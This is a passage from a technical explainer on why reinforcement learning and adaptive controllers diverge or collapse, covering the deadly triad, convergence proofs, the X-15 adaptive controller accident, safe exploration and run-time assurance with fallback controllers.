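| 100 | 2,200 | 3,960 | 1,760 |

Each update moves the first state's value towards the target but moves the target away nearly twice as fast. A smaller step size only slows the growth. At α = 0.01, w grows by 0.8% per update, so it takes about 970 updates to grow 2,200-fold.

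The example combines three ingredients, known together as the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of them stops the divergence:

- *Function approximation.* If each state has its own number, the first state's value approaches 0.9 times the second's and stops there. It will still be wrong until the learner also updates the second state, but it can't run away.
- *Bootstrapping.* If the target is the actual sum of rewards, which is 0, the update becomes w ← w + 0.1(0 − w) = 0.9w, and w shrinks by 10% each time.
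- *Data from another policy* (*off-policy* data). The learner can end up updating only the first step if the data come from a policy that does something else in the second state, because those later steps then reveal nothing about the policy it is evaluating. With the policy's own data, it would also update the step out of the second state. If that step ends the episode, it changes w by 0.1 · (0 − 2w) · 2 = −0.4w. An episode then multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 ≈ 0.65.

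Updating both states equally often doesn't guarantee convergence. If the second state leads back to itself 99% of the time, the policy visits it about 100 times for each visit to the first. Updating the states in that proportion shrinks w by about 99% per episode, whereas updating each state once per round makes w grow by about 3% per round on average.

Reinforcement learning can diverge even when it has enough parameters to represent every state's value correctly. Leemon Baird published an example in 1995 with seven states and eight parameters. All rewards are zero, and many settings of the parameters give every state its correct value. The parameters still diverge at any positive step size, even if the learner uses exact averages instead of random samples. The learner updates all seven states equally often, while the policy it evaluates always moves to the same state. Updating states as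 often as that policy visits them restores convergence.

### What the convergence theorems cover

*Q-learning* estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and moves it towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a table holds a separate entry for every state and action, the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1, even when another policy chooses the actions. The proof requires that rewards are bounded, that every entry is updated infinitely often, and that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These steps have an infinite sum, so an estimate can move as far as it needs to, but their squares have a finite sum, so random errors average out. The estimates converge because the discount makes the targets more accurate than the entries used to compute them. With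 γ = 0.9, if no entry is wrong by more than 10, no target is wrong by more than 9 on average. Once the entries are that accurate too, no target is wrong by more than 8.1 on average.

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proved that temporal-difference learning converges when it approximates the value as a weighted sum of fixed features. The learner must follow one fixed policy along a single endless run, so that it updates states as often as the policy visits them. The features must not duplicate one another, and the step sizes must shrink.

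They treat learning as two alternating steps: computing targets, then fitting the weighted sum to them. If both steps weight each state's error by how often the policy visits that state, the discount makes the first step shrink the overall error, and the second step doesn't enlarge it. Under any other weighting, the fit can enlarge the error by more than the discount shrinks it. In the two-state example, fitting w exactly to the first state's target multiplies w by 1.8.

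Learning can converge to an inaccurate answer. For one-step updates, the final error can be up to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve, or about seven times at γ = 0.99.

The theorem also covers only weighted sums. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear function for which temporal-difference learning diverges. They called it somewhat contrived and did not know whether a neural network could behave the same way. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites their work for the point that two of the three ingredients may be enough to cause instability.

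*Gradient temporal-difference* methods allow data from another policy. *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and Szepesvári, 2008) introduced the first one. The method estimates the average update that ordinary temporal-difference learning would make, then adjusts the parameters to make that update smaller. In the two-state example, the average update is proportional to 0.8w. The ordinary method adds this update to w, which moves w further from zero. The gradient method instead uses gradient descent to minimize half the square of 0.8w, which is 0.32w². The slope of this function is 0.64w, so with a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks w by 6.4%.

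The original method can be very slow, according to *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, which introduced two faster versions. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for a version with *eligibility traces*, which spread each correction over the states that came before it. Earlier proofs for that version required an extra step to keep the parameters within bounds.

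### A proof for policies instead of values

*Policy gradient* methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that these methods reach the best policy for linear systems with quadratic, undiscounted costs. This isn't obvious, because the cost is not a convex function of the policy's parameters. With three or more state variables, two policies can each have a finite cost while the policy halfway between them has an infinite one.

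The proof relies on a property called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²,

where C(K) is the cost of policy K, K* is the best policy and λ is a constant for the problem. If the slope is nearly zero, the cost must be nearly optimal, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor policy. The random starting states must vary in every direction, because otherwise the learner might never see what part of its policy does.

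The first policy must already stabilise the system. The earlier system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) shows why. With a cost of x² + u² per step and the policy u = −kx, the total cost from x₀ is

x₀²(1 + k²) / ((k − 1)(3 − k)),

for k between 1 and 3. The minimum is at k ≈ 1.62. Outside that range the loop is unstable or never settles, the cost is infinite, and there is no slope to follow.

A step size that is too large can also make learning fail. At k = 1.1 and x₀ = 1, the slope is about −99. A step size of 0.01 moves k to 2.09, and gradient descent then converges to 1.62. A step size of 0.02 moves k to 3.07, which makes the loop unstable.

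This guarantee therefore applies only if the designer already has a stabilising controller. Fazel and colleagues suggest that this requirement may be inherent to methods that search by small improvements. Methods that first estimate the system's equations and then design a controller can avoid this requirement. *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2020) extends the convergence result to systems with random disturbances and a fixed end time.

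### Where deep networks leave the theorems

Deep reinforcement learning violates several of these conditions. A neural network is nonlinear, and its internal features change as it learns. The policy also changes during training, which alters both the values to be learned and the states it visits. Many algorithms store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so most of their data come from older policies. Step sizes rarely shrink as the proofs require.

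*On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most deep algorithms still use ordinary temporal-difference updates, which treat the target as fixed. Its examples include the deep Q-network (DQN), known for learning Atari games, and soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both common in robotics. PPO trains on data from a recent policy, which removes much of the mismatch between the data and the current policy, but it still bootstraps with a nonlinear network.

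Gradient temporal-difference methods have stronger guarantees but have rarely appeared in deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) extended them to neural networks with targets that span several steps. Hanna told students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2025 that the field generally lacks results on convergence "or even stability" for the simplest and most practical off-policy methods.

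### How often the values diverge in practice

The largest early test suggests that deep networks are less fragile than the examples imply, though far from reliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs per setting, for a total of 57,456 runs. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate exceeded 100.

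No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with standard Q-learning showed soft divergence. Estimates often grew past a million and then fell back below 100. Estimates in the two-state example can also rise and then fall if the learner has one more parameter, u, to adjust. When van Hasselt and colleagues changed the values from w and 2w to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the estimates first rose sharply and then settled at 0.

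Weakening an ingredient of the triad usually helped:

| Change | Share of Q-learning runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Ten actual rewards before the estimate, instead of one | from 94% to 21% |
| Random replay, instead of strongly favouring surprising steps | from 77% to 52% |
| Small network, instead of a large one | from 67% to 53% |

The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like a table, with less interference between states. The larger networks still played better.

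A *target network* also helped. This is a copy of the value network that supplies the targets and is updated only occasionally, so a correction can't immediately move its own target. The copy doesn't remove the cause of divergence, though. In the two-state example, if w has time to settle between updates of the copy, it still grows 1.8-fold with each update.

Q-learning can also overestimate values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. Bootstrapping passes this excess back to earlier states. *Double Q-learning* reduces it by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. Double Q-learning with a target network had a soft divergence rate of around 10%.

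Agents with unrealistic value estimates tended to play worse, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. A policy that picks the highest-valued action needs only the right ranking, so overestimating every action's value by a similar amount does little harm. The runs were short, at about 20 million frames each, and covered only games, so unbounded divergence remains possible in longer runs or on other tasks.

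### Why identical training runs differ

Even if the values stay bounded, two runs of the same program with different random seeds can produce very different policies. The seed determines the network's initial parameters, the exploratory actions and the chance events in the simulator. Small early differences can grow because each policy collects its own training data.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). The p-value is hard to interpret because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will differ widely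 by chance. But many published comparisons used averages of five runs or fewer, and the experiment showed how much such averages can vary.

They also compared four algorithms. The table gives the mean score and its 95% interval on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot:

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) |
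| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| TRPO | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

The algorithm with the highest mean on one robot had the lowest on the other, and PPO's results were much more consistent on Hopper than on HalfCheetah. An algorithm's consistency therefore depends on the task.

The result of training also depends on details that a paper may not mention. Three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size. Enlarging PPO's policy network in one implementation lowered its Hopper score from 2,790 to 61.

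### Collapse after successful training

Training can also fail after a policy has learned its task. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated four-legged ant to walk. They kept the task the same for 50 million steps and repeated the experiment 30 times. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and could not relearn to walk efficiently.

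They attribute this to *loss of plasticity*, a decline in the network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, where a network loses an old skill but could learn it again. Most of the ant network's units had become *dormant*, or almost never active. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 5) for inputs between 0 and 1 always outputs 0. A small change in its parameters doesn't alter the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the unit off. The network's weights had also grown steadily, and its remaining units had become less varied.

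Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this because the training data keep changing. As the policy improves, it visits new states and earns different rewards, so the network must keep revising what it has learned. In a version of the task where the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

The mechanism is still in dispute. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, and *SingularClip* (2026) lists several competing accounts. Some concern the curvature of the training objective, which may leave gradient descent with fewer useful directions. In another, the parameters enter regions that gradient descent can't easily leave.

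### Normalisation, regularisation and resets

*Layer normalisation* rescales the activations in each layer of a network to a standard mean and spread. In the two-state example, the second state's value changes twice as fast as the first's because its feature is twice as large. If both features had size 1, both values would be w, and the update would be w ← w + 0.1(0.9w − w) = 0.99w, so w would shrink. A real network has many activations per state, so normalisation can equalise their overall size while keeping the states distinguishable. In a linear model, normalisation prevents divergence when a single step is repeated, but several steps together can still diverge.

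*L2 regularisation* pulls every parameter towards zero. A pull strong enough to prevent divergence can make the learned values badly wrong. With a pull of strength η, the two-state update becomes w ← w + 0.1(0.8w − ηw), so w shrinks if η is above 0.8. Zero is the correct value of w in that example. But a single state that leads back to itself with a reward of 1 has a true value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and with η = 0.8 its estimate settles at 1/(0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 1.1.

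*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses how the two techniques together stabilise temporal-difference learning. Its algorithm, PQN, uses them to train without a target network or a large replay buffer.

L2 regularisation slowed the ant's decline from loss of plasticity by keeping the weights small, but they became too small for the policy to consistently produce good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues got better results by adding *continual backpropagation*, which keeps replacing a small fraction of little-used units with freshly initialised ones while the rest of the network continues to work.

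A full reset reinitialises the whole network, which then relearns from the replay buffer. *AltNet* notes that performance drops sharply after each reset. One earlier remedy keeps several networks and resets them one at a time.

A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, dropout and Adam, a widely used optimiser, increased plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three simulated control tasks with noise added to the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks and helped more as the observations became noisier. But resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

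Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but help preserve it on easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, the main cause of failure was instability in temporal-difference learning. Gradual loss of plasticity mattered less, and preserving a network's ability to learn doesn't help much if its targets diverge.

### How to measure the reliability of a training method

A final score hides what happened during training. These two invented runs end at the same level:

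| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 2,800 |
| Run B | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 600 | 2,800 |

Run A's score never falls, while Run B's drops 80% below its earlier best. A developer who had stopped Run B at the fourth checkpoint would have kept a poor policy. The largest drop from an earlier best is therefore a useful measure within a run. For a controller, the failure rate at each checkpoint also matters, because the humanoid's failure rate in the DeepMind study went up and down while its average reward mostly improved.

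To check stability across runs, a developer trains with many seeds and reports the spread of results, the worst run and the share of runs that collapsed. The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference to detect, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends calculating it with a power analysis. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a difference half that size takes about 63.

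The choice of average can also hide failed runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the *interquartile mean*, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It makes comparisons less sensitive to one lucky run, and several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed when researchers used it with proper confidence intervals. But it can also exclude the failed runs that matter for reliability. If six runs score 3,000 and two collapse to 0, the ordinary mean is 2,250 and the interquartile mean is 3,000.

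Testers also need to separate variation between training runs from variation in one trained policy's behaviour, which *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined for Atari agents. If a policy's episode scores have a standard deviation of 1,000, the average over ten episodes has a standard deviation of about 316 from chance alone. Testing each policy on too few episodes can therefore make a consistent training method look erratic.

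Fixing the random seed helps a developer repeat a run, although some computations on graphics processors can still vary. It doesn't make the method more reliable, because a method that works with seed 7 may still fail with seed 8. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a single lucky seed is not evidence.

A few runs without a collapse are limited evidence that training is stable. If none of five independent runs collapses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of collapse is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. With 30 such runs, it is still about 10%. These bounds apply only to further runs with the same task, program, settings and length. For example, 30 ant runs that stopped at 3 million steps might have shown no collapse.

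Any training run could collapse, even if the probability is small, so the developer has to test the policy it produces. A developer who trains ten policies and keeps the one with the best test score has to test that policy again on new episodes. If all ten are equally good, the best score will be too high by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the test error, for the same reason that Q-learning overestimates the value of the best action.

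## Can a controller that keeps learning in service be kept stable?

Engineers can keep a learning controller stable in service if the system is simple and they limit what the learner may change. This is harder than keeping a frozen policy stable, because each update replaces the policy that a proof or test covered, and a bad update affects the real system until the next one corrects it.

### A proof that includes the learner

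Adaptive control has had proofs for this case since the late 1970s. The idea fits the one-number system, if its drift is now unknown:

x′ = ax + u, with u = −kx.

The state x returns to 0 only if the gain k is above a, but a is unknown. The controller therefore raises k while x is not 0, at the rate k′ = gx², where g sets the speed of learning.

For a frozen policy, a Lyapunov function depends only on the state. Here it has to include the learner's parameter as well:

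V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g).

- The first term changes at the rate x · x′ = (a − k)x².
- The second term changes at the rate (k − a − 1)k′/g = (k − a − 1)x².
- Together they give V′ = −x².

V never rises, so x and k stay bounded, and V keeps falling until x reaches 0. The unknown a appears in the proof but not in the controller, so the result holds for any a.

The proof doesn't limit how far the state strays before it returns. Under these equations, gx² + (k − a)² stays constant. With a = 1, g = 1 and a start at x = 0.1 and k = 0, the constant is 1.01, so the state climbs to about 1.005 before returning. If the actuator can't push harder than 1, it can't bring the state back from there. Learning 100 times as fast (g = 100) would lower the peak to 0.14.

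### How a small disturbance defeats the proof

Now add a constant push d, such as a steady wind:

x′ = ax − kx + d.

If k stopped growing at some stabilising value, the state would settle at d/(k − a). This isn't 0, so k′ = gx² would still be positive. The gain therefore never stops growing. Once the state changes much faster than the gain, x ≈ d/(k − a), and

k′ ≈ gd²/(k − a)², so (k − a)³ ≈ (k₀ − a)³ + 3gd²t,

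where k₀ is the starting gain. The gain grows roughly as the cube root of time.

In the equations above this does no harm, because a higher gain only holds the state closer to 0. A real controller, however, always acts a little late. Suppose that a = 1 and that each action responds to the state 0.1 time units earlier. At the edge of stability the loop oscillates steadily at a frequency ω that satisfies k cos(0.1ω) = 1 and k sin(0.1ω) = ω. The solution is ω ≈ 15.0 and k ≈ 15.1, and any higher gain makes the loop unstable. With g = 1, d = 0.5 and a starting gain of 2:

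| Time | Gain k | State x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.055 |
| 3,700 | 15.1 | 0.036 |

An engineer who watched only the state would see it improve until the loop became unstable. Growing oscillations then raise the gain even faster. Reducing the push from 0.5 to 0.1 would delay the failure 25-fold, to about 93,000 time units, but would not prevent it.

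In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that the leading adaptive algorithms of the time had this weakness. They simulated a system whose model had one state variable and left out a fast, well-damped response. With a target of 0 and a constant disturbance of 3, the output stayed at a small error for a long time while the gain drifted upwards, and then the loop became unstable. They found that the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, as in the calculation above.

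A disturbance that averages zero can cause the same drift. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the results. If the error and the signal contain the same oscillation, their product usually has a nonzero average (sin² averages one half), and the sum keeps growing. A disturbance oscillating at 8 radians per second made the gain drift this way.

The loop failed in a different way at 16.1 radians per second. The system's lag made each correction push in the wrong direction, which amplified the oscillation. A command signal at that frequency was enough to cause this, even without a disturbance. Filtering out high frequencies did not solve either problem.

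The 1983 report concluded that the algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and described a possible remedy called *sufficient excitation*. In this approach, the designer keeps the system moving with varied commands, mostly at low frequencies, so that the data hold the parameters near their correct values. But the modelling error or disturbance that such a system tolerates "may be extremely small".

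### Dead zones, leakage and projection

The standard remedies change the learning rule itself. Each of them stops the drift in the example, at a price.

A *dead zone* switches learning off while the state is close to its target. If k grows only when x is above 0.1, it stops growing at k = 6, where 0.5/(k − 1) = 0.1. The designer has to know how large the disturbance can be to make the dead zone wide enough. A dead zone of 0.03 would let k climb to 17.7, past the limit of 15.1.

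*Leakage* continually lowers the gain, for example with k′ = gx² − 0.01k. While the disturbance lasts, growth and leakage balance at k ≈ 3.6. But leakage continues after the disturbance stops. In the idealised equations without delay or noise, the gain then falls below 1, where the loop is unstable. About 350 time units after the disturbance ends, the state jumps to about 0.9 before the gain recovers.

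*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. With a cap of 10, the gain stops rising at 10 and the state stays at 0.056. The designer has to know a range that contains a good gain and no dangerous ones. If a could be as large as 12, a cap of 10 would rule out every gain that works.

| Learning rule | Final gain | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unstable after about 3,700 time units | – |
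| Dead zone of 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Leakage of 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 0.056 |

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Their result removes an earlier restriction on where the system may start, but covers only linear systems in which the controller can measure every state variable.

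### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew as high as 354,200 feet, where the air is too thin for control surfaces to work. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gains in flight. It learned only how strongly to respond and had no neural network.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation passed a preset size. The controller didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aerodynamics. Pilots generally rated it above the fixed-gain system in thin air, where it damped unwanted motions earlier during re-entry.

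The method depended on the oscillation being visible, and NASA found several ways for this to go wrong:

- The control linkages had some slack. As the aircraft re-entered thicker air, the gain should have dropped, but small movements disappeared in the slack and no oscillation warned the controller. The gain stayed too high until a larger disturbance took up the slack.
- Large pilot commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The gain then rose further when it should have fallen.
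- Electrical noise could drive the gain down. On one flight, control became so poor that the pilot switched to manual control of the small steering rockets.

The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. On two flights, pitch control used up all the available movement, and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

The aircraft with the MH-96 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, it went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

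- 10:31:07: arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbs the electrical system, and continues to do so for nearly three minutes.
- 10:34:01: Adams reports a spin.
- 10:34:30: the aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive.
- 10:34:37: the adaptive controller begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate.
- 10:34:54: the aircraft starts to break up.

The learning rule was only one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues also blame untested experimental equipment, a confusing cockpit display, and ground controllers who kept telling Adams he looked good despite clear signs of malfunction. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to the oscillation that the adaptive system induced, and think switching the system off would probably have prevented it. In NASA's slightly different account of the last seconds, the saturated controller could no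 longer damp the motions left over from the spin, and these motions overloaded the structure. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called the crash the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and with a newer adaptive controller, assuming each time that one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spinning dive and never recovered. The newer controller completed the flight. It starts from a conventional controller and uses a reference model of how the aircraft should respond. When an actuator reaches its limit, the controller calculates how much of the error this causes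 and leaves that part out of the learning. Otherwise it would keep changing its parameters to correct an error that only more actuator movement could fix.

Dydek and colleagues claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation only weakly supports this, because they had no recorded flight data from the crash, chose the fault themselves, and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller. In the actual crash, the electrical problem was intermittent and affected the displays as well as the controls.

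### Exploring only where recovery is proved

The adaptive laws above adjust a few numbers in an equation whose form is known. *Safe model-based reinforcement learning* tries to cope with less prior knowledge by learning part of the equation itself. It explores only in states from which a proof guarantees recovery:

1. Start with a policy and a region of attraction that holds for every model consistent with current knowledge.
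2. Take measurements inside this region, using only actions that keep the state there.
3. Use the measurements to rule out some of the models.
4. Recompute the region, and adopt a new policy only if the proof covers it.

The one-number system shows how the region can grow. Its dynamics are x′ = x + u + h(x), where h is an unknown force that is 0 at the target and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of x. The policy is u = −2x, clipped to [−1, 1]. With V = x² as before, the proof for positive x only has to show that x′ is negative.

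Before any measurement, h(x) could be as large as 0.5x. For x above 0.5 the policy applies its full force of 1, so in the worst case x′ = x − 1 + 0.5x. This is negative only for x below 0.667, so the first certified region ends there.

The controller now moves the state to 0.6 and measures a force of 0, with an error of at most 0.02. Beyond 0.6, the force can then be no more than 0.02 + 0.5(x − 0.6), and the worst-case x′ is negative up to 0.853. If later measurements also find no force, the region continues to grow:

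| Latest measurement at | Recovery proved from all x below |
|---|---|
| none | 0.667 |
| 0.60 | 0.853 |
| 0.85 | 0.937 |
| 0.93 | 0.963 |

The true limit is 1, but with this measurement error the region can never grow past 0.98.

The guarantee can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the force is 0 up to x = 0.7 and then rises by 3 per unit instead of the assumed 0.5. After the measurement at 0.6, the method would still certify recovery from every state below 0.853, but the system would actually diverge from any state above 0.775. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, accurate measurements of the state, and a force that doesn't change over time, because a worn bearing or a heavier load can make old measurements misleading.

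Certifying each new policy separately isn't enough either, because switching between stabilising policies can make a system unstable, as in the first section. If the same V falls under both policies throughout the region, switching between them is safe. If each policy needs its own V, the controller has to limit when or how often it switches.

Verifying the policy again after each update also takes time, even for a network as small as the quadrotor's in the verification competition. A controller that changes its policy many times a second can't be verified again at each update, so it needs either slower updates or a proof that covers the whole learning rule in advance, like the one for k′ = gx².

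### Queues that can grow without limit

Certificates of this kind are harder to use when random events can carry the state arbitrarily far away. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) notes that work on control-theoretic stability, including *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), mostly considers systems without such randomness. The paper's main example is a server that chooses which of two queues to serve. Jobs arrive at random, and attempts to serve them can fail. The state is the pair of queue lengths, the target is two empty queues, and a policy counts as stable if its long-run average cost is finite.

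The learner started with a random policy and had a single endless run, with no resets. Pavse and colleagues first tried a version of PPO that minimised the average queue length directly. An optimal policy for this objective is stable, but the learner never got there, and the queues grew in every experiment. Two problems reinforced each other:

- *Chance hides mistakes.* Serving an empty queue is a wasted action, but if no job arrives at that moment, nothing gets worse. Serving the right queue can look bad if a new job arrives. About 40% of the learner's actions served an empty queue.
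- *The network has to extrapolate.* As the queues grow, the learner leaves the states it has practised on. A network trained on queues of 10 jobs may be badly wrong about queues of 10,000.

Their remedy, STOP, adds the change in an energy-like function ℓ to the cost c of each step:

c + ℓ(next state) − ℓ(current state).

Let ℓ be the sum of the squared queue lengths, and suppose that one queue holds 100 jobs and the other is empty. If the server completes a job and none arrives, the queue shrinks to 99 and ℓ falls by 199. If the server wastes its turn and a job arrives, the queue grows to 101 and ℓ rises by 201. The ordinary costs of these outcomes are 99 and 101, a difference of 2. Adding the change in ℓ makes the costs −100 and 302, a difference of 402, which grows with the length of the queue.

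The extra term doesn't change which policy is best, provided the average of ℓ stays bounded under every optimal policy. Over a run, the changes in ℓ add up to its final value minus its starting value. If that total stays bounded, its average per step shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

STOP also compresses each queue length q to ln(q + 1) before the network receives it. Lengths of 10 and 10,000 become 2.4 and 9.2, which makes the extrapolation less extreme.

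In one two-queue test with squared lengths and no compression, STOP kept the total queue at 20 jobs or fewer with 95% probability after 100,000 steps. In four of six queueing problems, the full method matched or beat MaxWeight, a standard rule that is given part of the system's dynamics in advance. In the harder tests, the learner was unstable without the extra cost and did much worse without compression. Pavse and colleagues also report that STOP worked in a traffic-light simulation where existing deep learners failed, although the simulation limited the number of cars per lane.

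Choosing ℓ took some trial and error. Cubed queue lengths worked reasonably well throughout, while fifth powers made the costs vary too much in some problems. Under one very high load, every method was unstable. The theorem shows that the new cost has the same best policy, but it doesn't prove that PPO will find that policy or keep the queues short while it learns. STOP makes learning in service more stable in practice, but without the guarantee that a certificate gives.

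### Rare events that corrupt the policy

A disturbance can also damage what a controller has learned, even after the system has recovered. Schuitema, Caarls and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied this in *The Effects of Large Disturbances on On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple simulated walker. The walker learned by temporal-difference updates while receiving a sudden push about once every 50 time steps, or once in six footsteps. The pushes were too rare for it to learn to handle them, but frequent enough to spoil what it had learned. After the same amount of practice, it performed only about half as well as a walker that skipped the learning update whenever a push occurred. The difference remained in tests without pushes.

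An invented example shows how one push does this. Suppose a normal walking state has a learned value of 100, and a push throws the walker into a state worth −50. The learner lowers the values of the states before the push, even though they did not cause it. With the study's learning rate of 0.4 and discount of 0.99, the value of the last state before the push drops by an extra 0.4 × 0.99 × 150 ≈ 59. The study's learner also spread each correction over earlier states, so a state five steps back would lose about 63% as much.

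Faulty sensor readings were much less harmful. If a sensor reports the bad state for one step while the walker carries on normally, the next update mostly reverses the error. In the same example, the net loss is about 5 instead of 59. Schuitema and colleagues detected no effect from one false reading in every 50 or from occasional delays in the controller's timing.

Shrinking the learning rate over time also protected the walker, because each push then changed the values less. This walker eventually performed as well as the one that skipped updates, though it took longer. But a controller that has to adapt to wear needs to keep its learning rate up, which leaves it exposed to rare events.

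Skipping updates can also make a controller perform worse. When false readings came ten times as often, the walker that learned from everything adapted to them, while the one that skipped those updates did worse. The learner in the study also received the exact timing of each disturbance. A real robot would have to rely on a run-time monitor, which might miss some pushes and discard useful data through false alarms. The hardest case is a permanent change, such as a damaged leg. At first it looks like a series of outliers, and a learner that skips them all will never adapt to it.

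## What do learned controllers in service rely on in place of proof?

Most learned controllers in service rely on safeguards outside the policy, such as limits on where the system may operate, a monitor, and a simpler controller or a person who can take over. When the safeguards work automatically, engineers call them *run-time assurance*. This requires no proof about the learned policy, so it can also protect a system whose policy keeps changing, provided the designer accounts for the worst action the policy could choose.

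The idea doesn't depend on learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system pulled it out of the dive. The system predicts the path of a standard recovery manoeuvre, without judging how well the pilot is flying, and takes over when waiting any longer would bring that path too close to the ground.

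### Handing control to a fallback

The *Simplex architecture* applies the same idea to software. It has three parts: an unverified controller that normally does the work, a fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Let R be a set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and let τ be the total delay between a measurement and the fallback's first effect on the system. The switching condition is:

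- leave the learned policy in control if every state the system could reach within τ lies in R
- otherwise hand control to the fallback.

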